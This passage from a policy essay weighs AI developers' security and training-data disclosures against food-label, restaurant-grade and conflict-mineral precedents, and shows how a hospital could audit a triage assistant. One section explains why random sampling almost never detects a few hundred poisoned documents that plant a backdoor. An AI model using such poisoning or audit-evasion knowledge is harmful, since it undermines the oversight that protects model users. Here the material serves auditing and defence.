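| Anthropic | Yes, with exclusions | Several, in some detail | Planned, without results |
| OpenAI | No level on a common scale | A long list | Audits listed as a control, without results |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, by RAND level | Few | No results |
| xAI | Yes, in one phrase | Few | No results |

Anthropic published the most useful account of its security practices when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It named the groups it meant to stop, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, and said these protections did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. It also described specific controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

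OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lists controls for access, software development, suppliers and independent audits. An expert could learn something from this list, but the hospital could not, because it doesn't tell a layperson which attackers the controls would stop.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND security levels, which makes it the easiest of the four to compare with an outside standard. But the framework only recommends these levels, so it isn't evidence that the company has reached them.

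xAI claimed in its risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That is a claim about the present, which is more than Google DeepMind's recommendation offers. xAI gave outsiders very little with which to check it.

None of the four published the result of an outside team's attempt to steal its weights. This is the most serious gap, because a company's list of attackers and controls shows only what it intends to defend against and how. Many software companies commission general security audits and show the reports to customers who promise confidentiality. The hospital should ask the triage vendor for such a report. These audits are useful because they usually check whether a company follows the controls it has described, but they aren't designed to test whether a determined criminal gang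 could get in.

### Does detail help attackers?

Developers object that describing their defences would help attackers. RAND partly agrees, saying that companies hold significant information about their security that they cannot responsibly share. A network map, the name of a particular firewall or a list of the people who can copy the weights would save an attacker weeks of work.

The objection is much weaker for general information. Security engineers have long tried to design systems to stay safe even if an attacker knows how they work, as long as the keys remain secret. Two-person approval, for example, still works even though Anthropic has announced it. RAND also published its whole catalogue of attacks, with recommended defences for each level, so attackers can already read what a well-run company should do.

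Publishing the security level itself is a harder case. A developer that admits it can stop criminals but not foreign intelligence agencies tells those agencies that an attack would probably succeed. They would likely assume so anyway, and can test it more easily than the public can. Admitting to SL1, however, could attract amateurs and gangs who would otherwise not bother. A company in that position should fix the problem before publishing its level, but it shouldn't be allowed to withhold the level indefinitely.

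A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish their security goals and audit results, and to give the details of their defences to a regulator or auditor in confidence. For example, a developer could announce that it aims to protect its models against organised criminals, and that a named security firm spent six weeks trying to copy a named model's weights and failed. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, and the public would have an independently tested claim about the developer's security.

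Bad results should be published only after the company has had time to fix the problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay. Similarly, researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The length of the delay has to be set beforehand, because a company that can extend it whenever a repair is late can keep the finding unpublished indefinitely.

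Confidential disclosure requires a regulator with staff who can understand what it receives. Before the AI Office gained its full powers, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and they have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as theft. A regulator that collects every leading developer's security plans also becomes an attractive target. It would be safer for inspectors to read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

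Employees can help where inspectors are scarce. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that lets people who work with AI developers securely report possible violations. An engineer who knows that the weights are also on someone's laptop could expose a false statement that no outsider would think to question. The Commission has a separate channel for downstream companies, but the triage vendor would rarely know enough about a supplier's security to use it.

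### Inspectors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began giving outsiders inside access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's position, because METR is there by invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal authority.

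OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
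| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No general right announced | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are weak evidence of how the company treats outside testers in general.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives an example of redaction in practice. METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers got METR's conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. That is still much better than relying on Anthropic's own account, particularly as METR also said publicly that the company's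 August risk report had understated the acceleration.

A report on security would probably lose even more to redaction, because nearly every specific finding about a network is confidential, often for good reason. Its value would depend on whether the assessor can still publish a plain verdict, such as "we don't believe these controls would stop a criminal gang", after the company has removed all the findings behind it. Anthropic has no veto, which suggests that METR could. The effect of OpenAI's right to redact confidential information is harder to judge, because a company could argue that the verdict itself is confidential.

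It isn't clear that either arrangement covers security or training data. Someone with an employee's access might well learn about both, including which parent models' outputs went into a training set. But METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the pace of research and the company's account of its risks. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire for studying how models behave and work internally. None of the four specialises in breaking into networks or tracing the origins of datasets. An embedded assessor's presence therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the weights are secure, or that a training data summary is complete, unless the assessor has checked and says so.

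## How to evaluate a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule can fail even when every disclosure is accurate, because it may require the wrong information or nobody may act on what is disclosed. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in rules on training data. The specification gap is between a rule's goals and the fields it requires. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what companies can get away with. The impact gap is between a published disclosure and any change in what developers do. AI disclosure rules are too new to have much of a record, but older disclosure rules for food, restaurants and minerals show how these gaps open and how they occasionally close.

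### Matching the fields to the goal

Shen and colleagues start with a question someone might have and look for the least disclosure that would answer it. Some of their pairings follow, with the level of disclosure in brackets.

| What someone wants | Least disclosure that would provide it |
|---|---|
| To choose a product that doesn't train on personal data | A statement of whether it does (1a) |
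| To find out whether a model trained on their own details | Membership queries (2a) |
| To be sure that a developer didn't use their copyrighted work | Membership queries (2a) |
| To check whether test questions were in the training data | Membership queries (2a) |
| To judge whether the data represent a population | A large sample or the whole dataset (2b or 2c) |
| To choose a product whose data workers earned fair pay | Details of who labelled the data and for what pay (1b) |

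They found no policy that requires membership queries, which let people check whether a dataset contains a specific item. Yet privacy and copyright are two of the main reasons lawmakers give for disclosure. California makes developers say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but a novelist can't tell from a "yes" whether a particular novel is included.

Their list has no row for backdoors or inherited traits. A legislature could add fields that help investigators with both, such as parent models and dataset versions, without requiring anyone to release data. But no field would reveal planted documents that nobody has reported.

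### Food labels and who checks them

Many advocates of AI disclosure take American food labels as their model, but Shen and colleagues use them as their main example of weak enforcement. Most packaged food has had to carry nutrition facts since 1994. In that year and again in 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested 300 randomly chosen products. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the results (GAO 2008).

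| | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient figures within the permitted range, all nutrients | 87% | 91% |
| Products outside the range for vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Products outside the range for vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Products outside the range for iron | 32% | 31% |

Shen and colleagues cite the 48% as evidence that the labels were unreliable. That is fair for two vitamins in the first year of the rule, but most of the other figures were acceptable. FDA (1996) added that most errors were small and that laboratories had no good standard method for measuring vitamin A. The same labels can look poor or quite good depending on what one counts. A training data summary would have the same problem. If it had 20 fields and only the answer about parent models was false, it would be 95% accurate but would mislead the people looking for inherited traits.

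The FDA then stopped taking random samples, and GAO found that it had no plans to resume. Between 2000 and 2006, the FDA tested 1,651 other products and found violations in 24%. Investigators had often picked those products because the label was obviously wrong (one candy bar's label listed no fat or sugar), so the 24% is a poor guide to how often ordinary labels break the rules. The agency could not supply results for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired. Its labelling office had about ten full-time staff working on food labels. In roughly a decade, the FDA's actions over false or misleading labels had led to 21 seizures and two injunctions.

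Shen and colleagues say that federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over food labels. They cite POM Wonderful, a juice company that sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. Rivals might be useful checkers in AI too, since they know the business and would recognise an implausible account of a dataset. But they may have similar secrets to protect, which would make them reluctant to sue.

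The EU and California set very different penalties for breaking their AI laws. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate, Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost as much as 600,000 violations. Private parties can't collect these penalties, and to sue they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer breaking the disclosure law to publishing facts that could support a copyright suit. They recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough staff, and penalties that match the scale of the violation. The EU comes much closer to meeting these recommendations than California does.

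### Trans fat and sesame

Two changes to the food label show why a truthful disclosure can help or backfire. In 2006 the FDA added trans fat, which damages health, to the nutrients that labels must list. USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Labeling* reports that the trans fat content of food fell between 2005 and 2010 and that more products advertised having none. This comparison over time has no group of unlabelled foods, so other pressures may explain some of the decline. Still, the label plausibly helped, because it gave a specific number for something shoppers wanted to avoid, and manufacturers could replace the ingredient and advertise the change on the front of the packet.

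Sesame labeling had the opposite effect. Since January 2023, US law has required packaged foods that contain sesame to declare it as an allergen. Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* (2022) reports that many manufacturers, especially bakers, found it cheaper to add sesame and declare it than to keep stray seeds out of their other products. Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A all added it to foods that had not contained it before, so people with the allergy have fewer things to eat, even though the labels are accurate. FDA's *The FASTER Act* now warns them that foods they normally buy may contain small amounts of sesame.

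Anyone drafting an AI disclosure rule should ask what the easiest truthful answer would be. With food labels, the easiest way to get a good label was to remove trans fat, but the easiest way to get a legally safe one was to add sesame. In its Californian statement, which covers its generative AI services from Ads to YouTube, Google says that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Nobody could prove that false, whereas a developer that names particular sources risks being proved wrong. A rule that accepts "may include" therefore puts more precise developers at a disadvantage. Requiring "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each dataset would reduce that disadvantage.

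### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998, and for years this was the best-known example of a successful disclosure rule. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) also concluded that posting grades was effective. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the illness result was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

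The usual design for a study like this compares the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California:

$$\delta = \left(F^{\text{LA}}_{\text{after}} - F^{\text{LA}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(F^{\text{CA}}_{\text{after}} - F^{\text{CA}}_{\text{before}}\right) .$$

Here $F$ is the average number of admissions, on a logarithmic scale. The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole state equally, but it can't remove something that affected Los Angeles and did not affect much of the comparison group.

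Southern California had just been through the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they saw illness falling unusually fast in Los Angeles but not the spike before it. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed their grading. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) report that the model estimated that grading reduced illness by roughly 24 to 27% in Los Angeles and by about 27% in the other counties.

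Jin and Leslie accepted that a version of the model with a term they had left out was more trustworthy. They also suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho reply that the decline began in 1994 and continued at a similar pace across ten counties. The supposed effect of grading also appeared in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had hardly started on the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. That seems convincing to me as an account of the numbers

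, and if grading did improve hygiene in the neighbouring counties, the original comparison fails anyway, because it has no untreated group.

Grades may still be useful. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that diners responded to them. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspectors may also have become more generous, so better grades don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Healio (2018) reports that a study linked posted grades in New York City to a 5.3% decline in salmonella infections, a much smaller effect than the one first claimed for Los Angeles.

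Diners probably used the grades because each was a single letter in the window, visible just as they were choosing where to eat, and because another restaurant was usually nearby. A training data summary has none of these advantages.

### Conflict minerals

A US rule on minerals is a closer parallel to AI supply chains because it makes companies trace inputs through suppliers they don't deal with directly. Since 2014, companies that use tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold have had to report each year on whether these minerals may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Congress hoped the reporting would cut off money to armed groups that profit from the mines.

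GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. Of the companies that investigated their suppliers in depth, an estimated 62% still could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 15% could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. Those answers may be accurate, but companies may also be more willing to report a definite answer when it reflects well on them.

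GAO also compared violence from July 2004 to December 2022 in territories more and less exposed to the rule. After allowing for factors such as mineral prices and rainfall, it found no reduction. In the average exposed territory with informal gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95% compared with the years before the law. Earlier studies suggest that armed groups moved from the other three minerals to gold, which is harder to trace and mostly goes to jewellery markets that the rule doesn't cover.

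The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, disputed some of GAO's methods, though GAO says its adjustments made no material difference. The comparison is also weakened by the Congolese president's ban on mining in some of the exposed territories for about six months from September 2010, because the ban's effects are hard to separate from the rule's. GAO also reports that the rule has encouraged more responsible sourcing, and that experts had never expected it to reduce violence much on its own. There is fairly strong evidence that the rule failed to bring peace, but weaker evidence that it made things worse.

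The shift to gold suggests a risk in AI rules that require more detail about some kinds of sources than others. If the EU's list of crawled domains led developers to rely more on Common Crawl, which the list doesn't cover, an evaluation of only self-crawled data would find excellent disclosure even though that data made up a shrinking share of the text.

GAO cites reports that smugglers used paperwork from tracing schemes to pass off illicit minerals as legitimate. Similarly, a valid signature can accompany a false inventory. GAO's earlier work described the plants that process the ores as choke points in the supply chain, and popular base models occupy a similar position. One careful audit of such a model would serve every vendor that builds on it, and would cost far less than having each vendor investigate separately.

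### Software inventories

The specification gap is small for software inventories, because a list of names and versions is enough to find products with a flawed component. But the goal is to get flawed components replaced, and the tests of inventory tools did not measure whether companies with a full inventory do this sooner.

After the next flaw on the scale of Log4Shell, researchers could compare how long companies with and without searchable software inventories took to install the patch. They would need to match companies by size and number of security staff, because well-run companies are more likely both to keep inventories and to patch quickly.

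### Who uses AI documentation

Most research on AI documentation measures what developers wrote, and there is much less on whether buyers, auditors or rights holders used it. The clearest evidence of use comes from individual cases. Authors sued Anthropic after it acknowledged training on the Pile, and researchers used LAION's open index to find abuse images. These cases show that some people read disclosures and act on them, but not how often, because failures are rarely reported. For example, a hospital might download a training data summary, fail to understand it and buy the product anyway without anyone else finding out.

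Shen and colleagues rely on studies of consumers in other fields. They cite research showing that the 50 different disclosure forms for American home loans overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending, and that hardly anyone can absorb privacy policies. This is good evidence against writing AI disclosures for the general public, but weaker evidence against writing them for hospitals, which can hire experts and question a vendor before signing a contract.

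Interview evidence can be self-interested or second-hand. Industry representatives told GAO that the minerals rule had improved companies' tracing, but they had an interest in saying so. For its 2008 report, GAO heard from many health and consumer organisations that shoppers find food labels confusing, but these groups were describing other people's views. A useful survey of AI buyers would ask them to name the last purchase in which a disclosure changed their decision, and to report what the disclosure said. It would not ask whether they value transparency, because nearly everyone will say yes.

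Buyers also need alternatives. Shen and colleagues point out that if every good model trains on as much of the web as possible, a customer who objects to this has none. The triage vendor has more choice, because some open models have far better summaries than others. It can choose a traceable model if that model is also good enough at triage.

### Five measures

These cases suggest scoring a disclosure rule separately on five measures. A rule can do well on one and badly on another, as the sesame law did, and an average would hide the bad score.

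| Measure | Metric | Access needed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of models in use that have a disclosure, weighted by number of users | Public documents and a register of models | Models released before the legal deadline |
| Completeness | Share of relevant fields with a specific answer, counting "unknown" and "withheld" separately | Public documents | Fields that the law doesn't require, in the same developers' documents |
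| Accuracy | Share of checked statements that are true, and share of the training data that the disclosure accounts for | Training data, logs and contracts | Developers chosen at random, alongside those that attracted complaints |
| Use | Share of intended readers who made a different decision because of the disclosure | Interviews, purchasing records or an experiment | Similar buyers who did not receive it |
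| Effect on safety | Time taken to trace a known fault, and rate of serious faults in released models | Practice exercises, incident reports and independent tests | Similar models outside the rule, before and after the deadline |

Measuring coverage requires knowing how many models should have a disclosure. The AI Accountability Lab had to judge that for itself when it counted missing EU summaries. An official register would provide that number. Weighting coverage by users matters because otherwise a rule would look successful if it reached a hundred obscure models but missed the three most popular.

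A legal deadline allows the same kind of comparison as the restaurant study. Suppose that after the deadline the share of covered developers naming their parent models rises from 30% to 60%, while among developers outside the rule it rises from 25% to 45%. The rule's apparent effect is (60 − 30) − (45 − 25), or 10 percentage points, even though the share among covered developers rose by 30 points. Researchers should then repeat the calculation with a false deadline a year earlier. If they get about 10 points again, covered developers were already improving faster and the rule may have done nothing.

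Developers outside the rule could be hard to find, because a company that writes a summary for Europe will probably publish it everywhere. The comparison suggested in the table is therefore with fields that the law doesn't require. If developers started naming large public datasets after August 2025 but said no more than before about overlap with test questions, the law would be a likely reason. Jin and Leslie tried a similar comparison between foodborne illness and other digestive disorders, but it worked badly because the two followed different trends. Researchers would therefore first have to check several years of earlier documents to see whether the required and optional fields followed similar trends.

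Whether people use a disclosure is the easiest thing to test by experiment. Researchers could offer purchasing teams at 40 hospitals the same two products, one built on a base model with a documented fault, and give the training data summaries to half of the teams. If both halves chose the faulty product equally often, the summaries would have failed to guide buyers, however complete they were.

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure a disclosure rule's effect on safety. Better disclosure may help people discover faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the count could rise because the rule is working. Serious incidents are also rare and irregular. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that it would have been hard to detect even a 20% reduction.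 Timed exercises, in which someone announces an imaginary fault and developers try to find the affected models, would give faster results. But they measure readiness, and a developer that traces faults quickly may still release a lot of them.

### What a random sample can certify

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to draw documents at random from the training data and check whether each came from a declared source. If a fraction $p$ of the documents came from undeclared sources, the chance that a sample of $n$ documents misses them all is

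$$(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. An auditor who checks 300 documents and finds nothing wrong can say with about 95% confidence that less than 1% of the documents came from undeclared sources. That is a useful finding for a few days' work, but in a dataset of a billion documents, nearly 10 million could still be undeclared.

Planted documents are far rarer. If 250 of them, the number that created a backdoor in the poisoning experiments, sit among a billion, the chance that a sample of 300 includes even one is about

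$$300 \times \frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0075\% ,$$

or one in 13,000. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person around 100 years of full-time work. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted document, which could look like an ordinary web page.

An audit is more likely to miss even a common problem if the auditor can't always recognize it. Suppose 1% of documents are undeclared and the auditor checks a sample of 300. The chance of finding none is 5% if the auditor can recognize every undeclared document, but 22% if the auditor can recognize only half of them.

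Knowing the sources can help an auditor narrow the search. Suppose the auditor suspects a site that anyone can edit, which supplied a million of the billion documents and all 250 planted ones. A random sample of 300 documents from that site would include a planted one about 7% of the time, and a sample of 12,000 would do so about 95% of the time. Sampling from the full billion would require about a thousand times as many documents for the same chance. The narrower search works only if the developer recorded which documents came from the site and the auditor suspects the right site.

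An audit's results also depend on whether it samples by document or by token. A collection of 196,640 pirated books, the size of Books3, would make up only 0.02% of a billion documents, so 300 random documents would probably miss it. But books are long. If the average document had 1,000 tokens and the average book 100,000, the books would supply about 2% of the text. An auditor who checked the documents at 300 random positions in the text would find at least one of the books more than 99% of the time. Auditors should therefore sample by token when looking for large undeclared works and by document when interested in short web pages.

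This assumes that the sample comes from the data the developer trained on. A developer that handed over a copy without the pirated books would pass every time. The auditor needs some evidence that the copy matches the training data, such as hashes recorded before training or a rerun of part of the training.

A random sample can show that a disclosure has no large omissions, just as the FDA's sample of 300 products could reveal widespread errors about vitamins. But it can't show that a dataset is free of poisoned documents. If auditors sample the data and report that they found no planted documents, their report may be true and still provide almost no evidence of safety.

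### Applying the measures to the triage assistant

The hospital can measure coverage first by listing everything its assistant was built from. The vendor's notes, the base model and the closed model each need a disclosure, even though the vendor never worked with the closed model. If the hospital has documents for only the first two, its coverage is two out of three. Competing products would make a reasonable comparison group.

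To check whether a disclosure is complete, the hospital should decide which fields it needs before reading the vendor's answers. A short list might include the base model's hash, the names of its parent models and the versions of its public datasets. An answer such as "a variety of public sources" would count as missing. The hospital could also compare the answers with those for the previous version of the assistant to see whether disclosure is improving.

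The hospital can check accuracy only where it can get access, which probably means the vendor's 60,000 triage notes. An auditor bound to confidentiality could pick 300 notes at random and ask the three clinics, rather than the vendor, whether they supplied each one and had permission to share it. If all 300 passed, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 600 of the 60,000 notes had a problem. To be equally confident that fewer than 60 did, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 and find no problems. The hospital has no similar way to check the base model's corpus, so it should record the statements about that corpus as unverified.

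To make sure it uses the disclosures, a hospital's purchasing committee could write down beforehand which answers would make it reject the product, demand extra tests or negotiate a lower price. If no answer would change what the committee does, the hospital doesn't need to ask for the disclosures.

A practice exercise would give the hospital some idea of the effect on safety. The hospital could ask the vendor to imagine that someone had found poisoned pages in a particular Common Crawl archive, and time how long the vendor takes to say whether the base model was trained on that archive. A vendor with a good inventory would identify the base model within minutes, but might get no further because the developer's summary names Common Crawl without a version. It would be better to discover that before signing the contract, and to run the same exercise with a rival vendor.

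The hospital could not measure the effect on patients by itself. Suppose the assistant wrongly rates 20 urgent patients a year as non-urgent, and better disclosure would reduce that to 16. The difference of four is smaller than the expected chance variation of about $\sqrt{20+16} = 6$. Across 100 similar hospitals, the totals would be 2,000 and 1,600, and chance variation would be only about 60. Those hospitals could detect the improvement if they pooled their records, but to show what caused it they would need to compare their results with those of similar hospitals without the better disclosures.
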